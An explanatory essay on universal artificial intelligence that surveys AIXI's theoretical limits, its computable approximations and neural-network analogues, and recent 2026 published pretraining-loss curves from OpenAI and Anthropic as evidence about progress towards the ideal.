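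Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI has no remaining optimality property that is both non-trivial and independent of the reference machine. They still think AIXI may serve as a gold standard relative to a chosen reference machine. Their result depends on how broad the class of environments is. If the prior covers only ergodic Markov decision processes, for example, an agent that looks further and further ahead still learns to act optimally.

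### Why a constant overhead matters more for actions

Defenders of the theory often reply that the choice of machine matters only up to a constant, because any universal machine can run another's programs using a translator of fixed length.

This is a good reply for prediction. Suppose the translator is 100 bits long and a 1,000-bit program for the first machine produces the data. Solomonoff's predictor makes at most 1,000 mistakes on the first machine and at most 1,100 on the second. Over a million symbols, the difference hardly matters. It could matter over the first 50 symbols, where neither bound limits the number of mistakes, but the predictor receives the correct symbol after every guess, so it recovers.

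An agent may not get the chance to unlearn a bad prior. A difference of a hundred bits in description length changes an environment's weight by a factor of about 10^30, which is enough to determine the agent's first action. If one action leads to permanently high reward and the other to permanently low reward, the agent cannot correct a wrong choice. Even without such traps, an agent can hold a mistaken belief about an action forever because it never tries that action. And if the agent discounts later rewards, spending a long time unlearning a bad prior may not be worthwhile.

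The constant can also be small. If ε is 0.01, programs for the ordinary machine need at most seven extra bits to run on the dogmatic one. The translator in the other direction is longer because it must describe the dogmatic policy, but a policy such as "do nothing" has a short description. Requiring short translators in both directions would rule out complicated dogmas more easily than simple ones.

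### What Thompson sampling repairs

If AIXI's trouble is that it explores too little, an agent that explores more should do better. The statistician William Thompson suggested a simple way to do this in 1933. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016), in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, apply it to AIXI's setting. The agent:

1. updates the weights of all environments, as AIXI does;
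2. draws one environment at random, with chances proportional to the weights;
3. acts as if that environment were the real one, for long enough to collect most of the reward it cares about;
4. draws again.

AIXI averages over all its hypotheses, so it always obeys a threat that has 99% of the weight. An agent using Thompson sampling would draw a hypothesis without the threat about one time in a hundred. It would eventually break the rule, and if no punishment followed, it would permanently discard ν, the hypothesis that predicted the punishment.

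Leike and colleagues prove that the agent is *asymptotically optimal in mean*. In every environment it gives some weight to, the expected gap between its future reward and the best achievable from its current position shrinks to zero. This holds for any reference machine. On a single run, the agent may still make serious mistakes forever, as long as they become rare. In one of their examples, a better route may open at some unknown time, so the agent goes back to check infinitely many times and loses the same amount of reward each time.

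Judging optimality only "from its current position" is a serious weakness, because an agent in hell, where all actions are equally bad, is acting optimally. Leike and colleagues point out that an agent with this property must even explore every trap, because it might contain treasure. If ν were the true environment, Thompson sampling would eventually walk into the trap, while the dogmatic AIXI would be right to obey. The agent's losses compared with the best policy from the start become negligible per cycle only if it can recover from mistakes and its discounting meets mild conditions. Even then, the theorem gives no rate of convergence.

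Exploration can also reduce an agent's total reward. Imagine 101 slot machines. The first always pays 0.99, one of the others always pays 1, and the remaining 99 pay nothing. Over 100 pulls, an agent that maximises expected reward plays only the first machine and earns 1 less than an agent that knows which machine is best. Thompson sampling tries the other machines until it finds the one that pays 1, and earns about 50 less.

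Performing best on average from the start is therefore a different ideal from eventually performing as well as possible in each environment (asymptotic optimality), and an agent can satisfy one while doing badly on the other. For example, a self-driving car that had to try every cliff edge would be useless even though it was asymptotically optimal.

### What no program can calculate

Even with a fixed machine and prior, no program can carry out AIXI's calculations. AIXI's formula adds up the weights of all programs that reproduce the agent's history, but Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide, for every program, whether that program will ever finish. A program that has run for a year without output might be about to print the right observation, or it might run forever without printing anything. Running more programs for longer, and adding each program's weight when it produces a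 match, makes the sum rise towards the true value, but nobody can tell how much is still missing.

Some uncomputable things are easier to approximate than others. In *On the Computability of AIXI*, Leike and Hutter (2015) argue that an ideal agent can guide practical research only if it is *limit computable*, meaning that some program produces a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right answer, even if nobody knows when it has settled. AIXI is not limit computable because when two actions seem equally good to a hundred decimal places, more computation may never reveal whether they are exactly tied or one is slightly better. The usual definition for an agent with an unlimited lifetime causes another problem because it calculates rewards on the assumption that the agent survives forever.

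Leike and Hutter remove both problems by defining future reward step by step and accepting any action within a chosen margin of the best, which makes the resulting agent limit computable. Incomputability therefore does not prevent real systems from approaching AIXI's expected reward, but it means no one can know how long that would take or how close a system has come.

Programs that stop producing output also force a choice about values. No algorithm can rule out all such programs, so the probabilities AIXI assigns to the next observation add up to less than one. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) consider whether the missing probability could represent the chance that the agent dies or only ignorance.

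In one of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, a safe action always pays 1, while a risky action pays 2 but has a 50% chance of ending the interaction. The first reward is weighted by one half, and each later reward by half the previous weight, so the safe policy is worth 1. If the missing probability means death, the risky policy is worth 2/3. An agent that ignores the missing probability and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to one would value the risky policy at 2. They know of no strong argument that the missing probability corresponds to real danger. The best action can therefore depend on how one interprets the theory, even with the reference machine fixed.

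### Why no-free-lunch theorems do not settle the matter

Some critics think a general ideal of intelligence is impossible from the outset. David Wolpert and William Macready proved in 1997 that all search methods do equally well on average across every possible problem. Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter (2016), in *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution*, explain when this holds. Suppose a chemist looks for the best mix of chemicals for a drug by testing one mix at a time. The theorem applies exactly when shuffling the test results among the mixes never changes how likely a problem is. A problem in which similar mixes have similar effects is then as likely as any random rearrangement of its results. The results so far don't help the chemist choose which mix to test next, so a method that moves towards better results finds the best mix no faster, on average, than one that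 moves towards worse results.

Learning fails for the same reason. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) gives the example of a sky that people have classified as blue for a thousand years. If all sequences of colours are equally likely, the sky is as likely to be green tomorrow as blue. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* calls this assumption of uniformity misguided for any real situation.

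Hibbard proved a version for agents. He considers environments with a fixed number of states that never return to an earlier state, and he gives all of them equal weight. For each environment that gives a particular reward at some point, there is another that is identical except that it gives a different reward there. The agent acts the same way in both until it reaches that point, so the two rewards are equally likely. Every agent therefore gets the same score, the average of the possible rewards. This happens because the equal weighting makes the past useless as a guide to the future. Hibbard notes that the physical universe may also never return to an earlier state.

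These theorems don't apply to the Solomonoff prior because it gives orderly problems a higher probability than shuffled ones. Everitt and colleagues prove that some search methods beat others on average under this prior, but they also find that, under weak assumptions, no computable method does much better than random search.

Searching for a needle hidden in one of a million places shows why. It takes about 20 bits to specify the needle's location, so each version of the problem has about a millionth of the weight of a very simple problem. But there are a million versions, so their combined weight is large. Any method needs about half a million looks on average to find the needle, just as any agent needs a great many attempts to open the combination lock from the previous section.

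Favouring short programs does not guarantee that intelligence makes a difference. The indifference prior halves the weight for each extra bit of program length, yet all policies perform equally well under it for the agent's whole lifetime. The reply to the no-free-lunch theorems is sound, but it depends on a reference machine on which the right kinds of order have short programs.

### Agents inside the world

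*Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) compares AIXI to a person playing a video game. The player watches the screen and presses buttons, but nothing in the game can change how the player thinks. A real AI system runs on a computer that someone can damage, copy or switch off. AIXI is incomputable, so none of its hypotheses describes a world that contains AIXI.

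An obvious repair is to have the agent predict its own actions and observations as a single sequence. Wyeth and Hutter studied this idea in one of the simplest possible environments, where each action is 0 or 1 and the reward equals the action. They proved that for some sequences of actions, the predictor never becomes permanently certain of this rule. No program can generate those sequences, and nobody knows whether the agent would produce one. Rescaling the predictor's probabilities so that they add up to one solves the problem in every deterministic environment, though probably not in random ones. The case against this repair is therefore weaker than critics had assumed.

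A more thorough repair uses a *reflective oracle*, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult the device themselves, and answers at random when a definite answer would lead to a contradiction. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute used it to define a version of AIXI that is no harder to compute than the environments it considers. This agent can consider worlds that contain agents like itself. Wyeth and Hutter think highly of this approach, partly because a limit-computable oracle exists. They think its main weakness is that it assumes unlimited computing power, which leaves it unclear how the agent would reason about improving itself.

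Alexander Meulemans and colleagues build on this work in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*. Their agent starts with a Solomonoff prior over whole universes, each of which includes the agent, its surroundings and any other agents. It predicts its own actions as well as its observations. If the true universe is among its hypotheses, its predictions converge to the truth, even when other agents are learning about the agent at the same time. The oracle ensures that the hypotheses include the true universe.

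The new agent can also make different choices. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both betray. When an agent plays against an exact copy of itself and treats its choice as independent of the rest of the world, it betrays the copy. An embedded agent takes its own choice as evidence of what the copy will do, so it can rationally cooperate. Meulemans and colleagues derive this reasoning from the prior. The prior gives a higher probability to a universe with two similar agents than to one with two unrelated agents, because the first has a shorter description.

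Philosophers disagree about whether agents should treat their own choices as evidence in this way (*evidential* decision theory) or consider only what those choices cause (*causal* decision theory). The extension treats AIXI as part of the world, but its supporters have to take a side in that dispute. They still have to choose a reference machine, because the extension keeps the Solomonoff prior.

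### Worlds too big to learn

An agent that is part of the world is smaller than the world. In 2024, Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton proposed the *big world hypothesis*, which holds that an agent may lack the capacity to learn the best fixed policy and should instead keep adapting to whatever it currently faces. AIXI doesn't have this problem because it has the capacity to consider every hypothesis.

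Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, express the idea mathematically. Their agent is a machine running inside a much larger computation, such as the Game of Life, in which simple rules turn the cells of an endless grid black or white. The agent can be any size, but the grid is always bigger. They score the agent on how far it can keep making its behaviour more complex while still predicting that behaviour from past experience. On this measure, any agent that stops learning does worse than it could, however large it is.

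That conclusion depends partly on the measure, which rewards an agent for finding new things to learn. An agent with a simple job in a stable environment could stop learning without much loss. But if the hypothesis is true, agents with broader tasks have no fixed endpoint to converge on. What a small agent should remember depends on its environment and task, so two agents of the same size might do best to remember quite different things.

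Bennett (2023), in *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence*, argues more radically that software does nothing until hardware interprets it, so claims about the intelligence of software alone are always relative to an interpreter. He treats AIXI's dependence on the reference machine as one case of this. He proposes describing the agent as part of its environment and preferring the policy compatible with as many outcomes as possible, rather than the one with the shortest description. He proves that this rule is the best for learning from few examples if the physical set-up is fixed and all tasks are equally likely. Bennett defends equal likelihood as the impartial assumption, but it is still a choice about how to weight tasks, and the upper bound he obtains varies with the set-up.

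### The best program for a given machine

Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian offered an ideal for limited agents in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995). They ask which program a given computer should run, where AIXI's definition asks which action is best regardless of the cost of finding it:

```
best program = arg max  V(l, M, E)     over all programs l that machine M can run
                  l
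```

V(l, M, E) is the expected value of running program l on machine M in the environments E. A program that finds the perfect action an hour too late has a low V. An agent is *boundedly optimal* if its program has the highest V of any program its machine can run in those environments. A machine with finite memory can run only finitely many programs, so a best one always exists, although finding it may be extremely hard.

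The best program depends on the hardware. Suppose letters reach a sorting machine once a second. A quick program takes half a second per letter and gets 90% right. A careful program takes two seconds and gets 99% right, but it misses every second letter, so it sorts fewer than half correctly. On a computer four times as fast, the careful program keeps up and is the better choice. The best program also depends on the task, since one that is best for printed addresses may be poor at handwriting.

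Russell and Subramanian also define a looser standard that depends less on the hardware. A program meets it if, on a machine faster by some constant factor, it does at least as well on sufficiently complex problems as the best program does on the original machine. The constant factor resembles the constant overhead in Kolmogorov complexity. It lets one design be good on many machines, but the environments still have to be specified.

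Bounded optimality is the more realistic ideal for systems that people build, and its best programs approach AIXI's score as machines get larger, provided that environments are weighted by the Solomonoff prior and time spent computing doesn't lower the score. This follows from Leike and Hutter's result that computable policies can come arbitrarily close to AIXI's score. A program could store AIXI's action for every situation in the first k cycles, with k so large that later rewards hardly count. Such a table would be impractical. With ten possible observations per cycle, twenty cycles would need more than ten billion billion entries, and nobody could work out what the entries should be.

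Developers train and select systems for particular tasks, such as writing code and answering questions, under limits of time and cost. With more hardware, the best program gets closer to the best possible performance on those tasks. Two companies with similar hardware and customers could arrive at much the same program without either getting close to AIXI. To approach AIXI, they would have to keep broadening the tasks towards all computable environments, the vast majority of which no customer will ever need.

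## Experiments with programs that approximate the ideal

Leike and Hutter proved that programs can come arbitrarily close to AIXI's score, but the lookup table that would do this has no practical use. Researchers have looked for methods that need less computation. Some replaced the parts of AIXI's formula that no computer can carry out. Others trained neural networks and tested whether they learned to predict as Solomonoff's predictor does. More computing power helps in both cases. But these programs approach the best performance possible with a limited set of hypotheses or on a particular collection of data, which can be far from AIXI's.

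### Trying every short program

Hutter's own computable version is AIXItl, which Hutter describes in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*. The letters t and l stand for limits on time and length. AIXItl considers every policy that a program of at most l bits can carry out in at most t steps of computation per cycle. Besides an action, each program has to output an estimate of the reward it will go on to collect. AIXItl then proceeds as follows:

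1. Before it acts at all, it searches through all proofs up to a fixed length and keeps the programs that provably never overestimate their reward.
2. In each cycle, it runs every remaining program for up to t steps.
3. It takes the action of the program with the highest estimate.

AIXItl requires a proof that a program never overestimates its expected reward, because otherwise it could select a useless program that outputs an enormous number. This makes AIXItl at least as good as any program within the same limits that has such a proof.

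AIXItl requires too much computation to be practical. Each cycle takes about t × 2^l steps, because the number of possible programs doubles with every extra bit and AIXItl cannot identify in advance which ones are worth running. There are about 2.5 × 10^30 strings of up to 100 bits (about twelve characters of text). A computer that ran a billion billion of them per second would need about 80,000 years to choose one action.

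Faster computers barely increase the length of the programs AIXItl can consider. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein et al.) estimates that effective computing power grows about tenfold a year, counting better hardware, higher spending and more efficient algorithms. Even if a brute-force search benefited from all of that growth, which is doubtful, a tenfold increase would let AIXItl consider programs about 3.3 bits longer. Ten years of growth would add 33 bits, or roughly four characters.

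The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber has proposed ways around this, including the *speed prior* (2002), which makes slow programs less probable as well as long ones. Roughly, a program's weight halves with each extra bit and with each doubling of its running time. A 10-bit program that takes 1,024 steps then has about the same weight as a 20-bit program that finishes in one step. Computers can approximate the resulting predictions to any accuracy, because programs that have already run for a very long time can no longer change them much.

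The speed prior uses different weights, though, so it defines a different ideal. An agent that uses it will be slow to accept that it lives in a world with simple laws that take a lot of computation to work out. It could achieve the best possible average under its own weights and still fall short of AIXI's score.

Schmidhuber's *Goedel Machines* describes a program that starts with ordinary methods and rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the rewrite is an improvement. The machine doesn't have to run every program in every cycle, but it misses any useful change that it cannot prove is an improvement.

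*Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) finds that sequence prediction of Solomonoff's kind would be efficient if a fast program could estimate the length of the shortest program that prints a given string within a time limit. There is good reason to doubt that any fast program can, because modern encryption depends on short, fast programs whose output looks random to anyone without the key. If a cipher and its key take 3,000 bits to write down, Solomonoff's predictor makes at most 3,000 mistakes on the output, however long it is. As long as the cipher remains unbroken, a practical predictor will do no better than chance on such output, and no feasible amount of computing power will bring it closer to the ideal.

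### A scaled-down AIXI that played games

Veness, Ng, Hutter and two colleagues built the first practical agent that approximates both AIXI's prediction and its planning (*A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, 2009). The agent, MC-AIXI-CTW, keeps the structure of AIXI's formula but uses a more limited predictor and a planner that samples possible futures instead of following them all.

The predictor uses *context tree weighting* (CTW), which predicts each bit from the bits just before it. A context tree is a simple rule that might, for example, use one probability for the next bit if the last bit was 1, another if the last two bits were 1 and then 0, and a third if both were 0. These probabilities come from counting. If a context has come up four times and was followed by a 1 three times, the estimated chance of another 1 is (3 + ½)/(4 + 1), or 0.7. Trees that take more bits to describe start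 with less weight, as in the Solomonoff prior. The tree above takes five bits to describe if trees can use at most the last three bits, so its starting weight is 1/32.

CTW averages over all trees up to a chosen depth. There are 458,330 trees that use at most the last five bits, and over 200 billion that use at most the last six. Because these trees share most of their branches, the algorithm can update the whole average by following a single path, so the work grows only in proportion to the depth. Veness and colleagues adapted CTW for an agent by treating past actions as part of the context while predicting only observations and rewards.

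The planner cannot follow every future either. With 4 actions and 16 possible responses to each, looking six cycles ahead involves about 69 billion futures. MC-AIXI-CTW uses *Monte Carlo tree search*, which builds up a partial tree of futures by repeating four steps:

1. Follow the tree from the present to its edge, choosing actions that have done well so far or that earlier simulations have rarely tried.
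2. Add a new point to the tree.
3. Choose random actions from there to the planning limit, drawing each observation and reward from the predictor.
4. Add up the rewards and update the averages for every action along the path.

When time runs out, the agent takes the action with the highest average. In the first step, it picks the action for which this quantity is largest:

```
average reward  +  C · √( ln T / n )
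```

The average is scaled to lie between 0 and 1. T is the number of simulations that have reached this point, n is how many of them tried the action, and C sets how much the search explores. Suppose that C = 1, that 100 simulations tried action A and averaged 0.6, and that 10 tried action B and averaged 0.5. A then gets 0.82 and B gets 1.19, so the next simulation tries B, which a few bad draws may have made look worse than it is.

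The small test games included mazes, tic-tac-toe and a poker game with three cards. In a version of rock-paper-scissors, the opponent repeated rock after winning with it and otherwise played at random. A context tree can represent this opponent because its habit depends only on the previous round. Veness and colleagues found that average reward on these games rose with experience until it was at or near the best possible. Learning was slow, taking thousands of cycles for a small maze and millions for the poker game. The search simulated hundreds to many thousands of futures per move, depending on the game.

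The hardest test was a version of Pac-Man in which the agent could see very little. In each cycle it received 16 bits, which covered the walls around it, any ghosts or food in a straight line of sight, whether it could smell food nearby, and whether a power pill was active. It started without knowing the maze's layout or the rules. It learned to avoid walls, look for food and run from ghosts. It had not learned to chase ghosts after eating a power pill, and it sometimes moved erratically in long, empty corridors. Its rewards were still increasing as it gained experience.

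A shorter paper on the same agent, *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* (2010), states that AIXI's generality "can be largely preserved" in a practical program. The same code learned quite different games without changes to its basic method, which was unusual at the time. But the program's set of hypotheses was vastly smaller than AIXI's. Suppose an environment prints some number of ones, then the same number of zeros, and then starts again with a new number. A very short program can produce this sequence, so AIXI would learn it easily. No context tree of fixed depth can learn it, because the runs may be longer than the tree can look back.

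With enough simulations, the planner's choices converge to the best ones under the predictor's model, and the predictor does well if some context tree describes the environment well. More computing power therefore brings MC-AIXI-CTW closer to the ideal agent for environments that context trees can describe. Approaching AIXI would require continually enlarging the set of hypotheses, but the shortcut that reduces CTW's computation depends on the hypotheses being trees.

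MC-AIXI-CTW is now mainly of historical interest. Joel Veness and David Silver, who helped develop it, later worked on the DeepMind program that learned to play dozens of Atari games from screen images (2015). That program used a neural network to estimate future reward and did not plan ahead. DeepMind's MuZero (2019), which learned chess, Go and Atari games, was closer to the earlier design because it learned a model of each game and planned with Monte Carlo tree search. But it made its predictions with a neural network and kept no explicit weights on competing hypotheses. The large practical gains came after researchers gave up those weights, which had tied MC-AIXI-CTW to the theory of AIXI.

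### Replacing planning with learning

Theorists responded by defining ideal agents that look more like the systems people build. Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed *Self-AIXI* in 2023. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) describes it as a way to approximate AIXI's policy without an exhaustive search. Like AIXI, Self-AIXI has a mixture of hypotheses about its environment, but it also has a mixture of hypotheses about its own policy. For each available action, it estimates the reward it would get by taking that action and then behaving as it predicts it will. It takes the action with the highest estimate. This makes its behaviour a little better than it predicted, so it updates its predictions about itself and bases its next choice on the improved policy.

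The method can get stuck. In Legg and Hutter's playground slide example, the large reward comes only after an unrewarded climb. If the agent starts out nearly certain that it would sit still at the top, climbing looks pointless, so it stays at the bottom and never learns that it would have slid down. AIXI would not make this mistake if it knew how the slide worked, because its planning assumes that it will take the best action at every later step. A theorem in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* implies that Self-AIXI does not always converge to AIXI.

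The original theory also had a gap. Catt and colleagues assumed that the agent's own policy was among the policies it considers, but they didn't give any set of policies for which this is true. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) points out this gap and fills it with a reflective oracle, the hypothetical device that also lets AIXI reason about agents like itself.

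*A Model-Free Universal AI*, by Kim and Lee, introduces an agent called AIQI. It does not model its environment, but uses universal induction to predict how much reward will follow each action, given everything that has happened. Many practical learning programs, including the 2015 Atari program, are also *model-free* in this sense. Kim and Lee proved that AIQI eventually comes within any chosen margin of the best achievable future reward, if its hypotheses include the true relationship between its actions and later rewards. They also proved that it is not self-optimising.

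This result weakens one objection to the convergence claim, since an agent evidently doesn't need AIXI's explicit planning to perform nearly as well in the long run. But AIQI still relies on universal induction, which no computer can carry out, and the theorem doesn't establish how well a neural network of a given size would perform in its place.

### Neural networks trained on random programs

In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) tried to train neural networks to approximate Solomonoff's predictor. They generated random programs for a universal Turing machine, ran them for a limited time and used the output as training data. The networks saw only this output, one symbol at a time, and learned to assign probabilities to the next symbol. The researchers tested several network designs, including the transformer, which is the basis of current language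 models.

This should work in principle because the Solomonoff prior, like the training data, comes from random programs. Solomonoff's predictor therefore has the lowest average loss on such data, apart from the effect of the time limit. Each training step that lowers the loss brings the network closer to that predictor.

Nobody can compute the Solomonoff ideal, so Grau-Moya and colleagues could not measure exactly how far the networks fell short of it. They could measure this for simpler sources, such as random context trees, where CTW is the best possible predictor. The best networks came close to CTW on these sequences, though nobody had programmed the algorithm into them. On the output of random programs, larger networks predicted better than smaller ones, and some of what they learned carried over to other kinds of sequence.

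The sequences were only a few hundred symbols long, and most random programs stop early or repeat something simple, so the networks had relatively few complicated patterns to learn from. Peter Bloem's *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation* (2025) replicated the finding that larger models do better and extended it to real-world data. Models trained first on random computations learned the real-world data faster than models trained from scratch. The patterns in random computation evidently have something in common with those in real-world data.

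Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2026) review this line of work and apply it to language models in *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks*. They argue that a network which learns to predict the next symbol across many different tasks also learns to do Bayesian inference about which task it faces. This inference happens *in context*, meaning in the network's response to the symbols it has seen so far, while its parameters stay fixed.

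Suppose one such network trains on tosses of coins whose probability of heads is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. After four heads in a row, the best prediction for another head is 5/6, or 83%. A second network trains on coins of which half are fair and half have two heads. After the same four heads, the best prediction is 97%. Both networks predict as a Bayesian would, but with different priors, which they learned from their training data.

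A network trained on the output of random programs has a prior that resembles Solomonoff's, but a language model's prior comes from the people and machines that produced its training text. That prior gives high weight to legal arguments and recipes and almost none to most short programs. Language models may well approximate Bayesian inference, as the review argues, without approximating Solomonoff's version of it.

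### Why better prediction means better compression

Arguments that language models are steps towards the ideal usually rely on compression. A perfect compressor would shrink any data to its Kolmogorov complexity. Language models learn to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one), which amounts to learning to compress.

A small calculation shows why. Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 to the three tokens of a short message. A technique called *arithmetic coding* starts with all the numbers between 0 and 1. At each token, it narrows the range to a part whose share of the whole equals the token's probability. After three tokens the range is 1/2 × 1/4 × 1/8 = 1/64 wide, and it takes about six binary digits to pick out a number in a range that narrow. A receiver with the same model can retrace the steps and recover the message. In general, as *Haiku to Opus in Just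 10 bits* (2026) explains:

```
compressed length in bits  ≈  Σ  −log₂ p(token | all earlier tokens)
```

Here that gives 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 bits. The sum on the right is also the loss that developers minimise in training, apart from the base of the logarithm. A model that assigned 1/2 to each token would have a loss of 3 bits, so the file would be half as long. One can therefore calculate how well a model compresses from its loss, without building the compressor, as *Benchmarking Language Modeling for Lossless Compression of Full-Fidelity Audio* (2026) points out.

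Delétang and colleagues (2023), in *Language Modeling Is Compression*, used this to test Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model with 70 billion parameters, on data other than text. The figures give the compressed size as a percentage of the original:

| Data | Chinchilla 70B | Specialised compressor |
|---|---|---|
| Patches of ImageNet photographs | 43.4% | 58.5% (PNG) |
| LibriSpeech recordings | 16.4% | 30.3% (FLAC) |

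This is evidence of generality, because a model trained mainly on text beat widely used formats that engineers had designed for images and sound. It presumably did so by picking up regularities in each file while processing it, like the networks in the previous section.

The percentages leave out the size of the model. At two bytes per parameter, Chinchilla takes up 140 gigabytes, and a receiver needs all of it to unpack the files. By these figures, the model plus compressed images would take up less space than PNG files only for collections of more than about 930 gigabytes. The omission matters for the comparison with Kolmogorov complexity, which counts the whole program. The sender can avoid sending the parameters by transmitting the short program that trains the network, so that the receiver can train an identical copy as the data arrive. The total must then include the network's losses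 from the beginning of training, when it still predicts badly.

*Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) compared about thirty public language models and found that their average benchmark scores rose almost linearly with how well they compressed text. The benchmarks covered knowledge, coding and mathematics, and the models compressed text from matching areas. The finding supports using loss to predict a model's performance on tasks people have written down, but these are a much smaller set than all computable environments.

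### OpenAI's pretraining losses

The leading companies kept the losses of their best models secret until November 22, 2026, when Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Pachocki argues that the intelligence of modern AI comes mostly from training a compressor on a very large body of data, and that other methods mostly make use of what this produces. Pachocki wants developers to adopt a shared measure of progress on compression to help them set common safety standards.

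The proposed measure is *log-perplexity*. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains how to calculate it. If the model is given "I really like" and the actual next word is "chocolate", the score for that word is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to it. Log-perplexity is the average of these scores over all tokens in a text, and dividing it by 0.693 converts it to bits per token. OpenAI measured it on code from its own codebase that it had kept out of training. It tested only base models, which have not gone through the later stages that teach a model to reason at length and follow instructions.

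The log-perplexities in this table are OpenAI's, as listed in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The other columns are calculated from them.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Bits per token | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 1.43 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 1.31 | 40% |
| Model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | about 0.76 | 1.10 | 47% |
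| Range in which OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 0.98–1.01 | 50–51% |

These differences add up over a text. A drop from 0.99 to 0.76 makes the correct version of a typical 100-token passage about ten billion times more probable.

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, analysed the figures two days later in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), fitting two straight lines to the data. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. The Swedish news site Techkoll reports in *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) that the factor ranges from about four to ten, depending on how the trend is fitted.

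The sudden change may have a fairly mundane explanation. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up pretraining. Once it solved the problem, it could apply two years of accumulated research at once, along with computing power it had not been able to use. If so, the steep part of the curve is partly a recovery, and extending it into 2027 would be a mistake. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, mentions two technical concerns. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens, which may distort comparisons with earlier models, and the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. The post expresses doubt about this but notes that the test set is small.

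Anthropic's data make a pure artefact less likely. On December 4, the company's chief science officer published its loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Techkoll reports that METR found Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's. The two companies used different test data, so their loss levels are not comparable.

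Loss has been a poor guide to ability over some periods. According to Don't Worry About the Vase, the loss of OpenAI's base models hardly improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. During that time, the company's models progressed rapidly and learned to reason through long problems. Most of that progress came from reinforcement learning, a later stage in which models practise tasks and training reinforces whatever succeeds. Kaplan stresses that pretraining loss does not depend on this stage. At Anthropic too, large-scale reinforcement learning raised capabilities a great deal and left loss almost unchanged.

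In 2026, by contrast, OpenAI's loss dropped sharply, but two broad indexes of AI capability, one from the research group Epoch AI and one from METR, show no matching break. METR researchers hypothesized on December 5 that models also differ in how well they use additional output, such as long chains of reasoning. Gains in that skill could raise benchmark results while loss stays flat, and slower gains could hide an improvement in loss. If they are right, an agent's performance depends on compression and at least one other ability, and these can improve at different times.

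### Human data and all computable environments

The falling losses show that successive models have become better at predicting text and code written by people and, increasingly, by machines. This is strong evidence that pretraining can still improve AI at work that consists of text and code, but much weaker evidence that AI systems are converging towards AIXI.

The published curves show the models' loss falling, but nobody knows how low it could go. Every program contains choices that no predictor could foresee, such as what its author decided to call a variable. Even Solomonoff's predictor, given the same training data, would have a loss well above zero on OpenAI's code. If its loss were 0.65, a model at 0.70 would be nearly perfect, but if it were 0.2, the same model could still improve a great deal.

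A more basic problem is the choice of test data. The Solomonoff prior spreads its weight over the output of all programs, and OpenAI's codebase is one very unusual source. A developer could lower the loss on that codebase by adding more Python to the training data, without improving the model's predictions about a strange new game or the output of a random program. Those predictions might even get worse, because a network of fixed size has limited capacity.

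Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, combined the best public training methods of each year from 2019 to 2025 with the best public data of each year. Better data made training 12 times as efficient over the period, while better models and methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. The experiments were small by industry standards and used fairly easy, mostly multiple-choice questions. Even so, they suggest that much of the gain came from choosing text that suits the tasks people test for. An improved architecture would count towards convergence on AIXI, but better-chosen data mostly gives a system more relevant experience, which would help AIXI too.

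AIXI chooses actions as well as making predictions, and a low loss on existing text doesn't show whether a model would look for information it lacks. Reinforcement learning trains models to act, but on tasks that developers choose.

A better test of convergence in score would have each successive model from one company learn, from experience alone, to predict and act in environments generated by random programs of many lengths. Legg and Veness's approximation of the universal intelligence measure already tests small agents in roughly this way. If each generation did better without special training, the case for convergence would be much stronger. Chinchilla's results on images and sound, and the networks that learned from random programs, give some reason to expect this improvement. But photographs and speech come from the same world as the text Chinchilla learned from, and the other networks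 had trained on the kind of data the test would use.

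## How far people are from the ideal

The claim that AI will pass people on its way towards AIXI assumes that people are far below the ideal. Most of the support for this assumption comes from thought experiments, but a few researchers have measured people against programs directly. Tests made from random programs could show where both people and machines stand.

### Armstrong's argument

In *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, Stuart Armstrong imagines a complicated Turing machine picked at random. He expected people to be "pretty hopeless" at predicting what it would do, and concluded that they would probably score very low on AIXI's scale. People solve many problems, but mainly those presented in a form that suits human learning. When psychologists speak of general intelligence, or *g*, they mean that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. All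 of those tests could still lie within a narrow human range.

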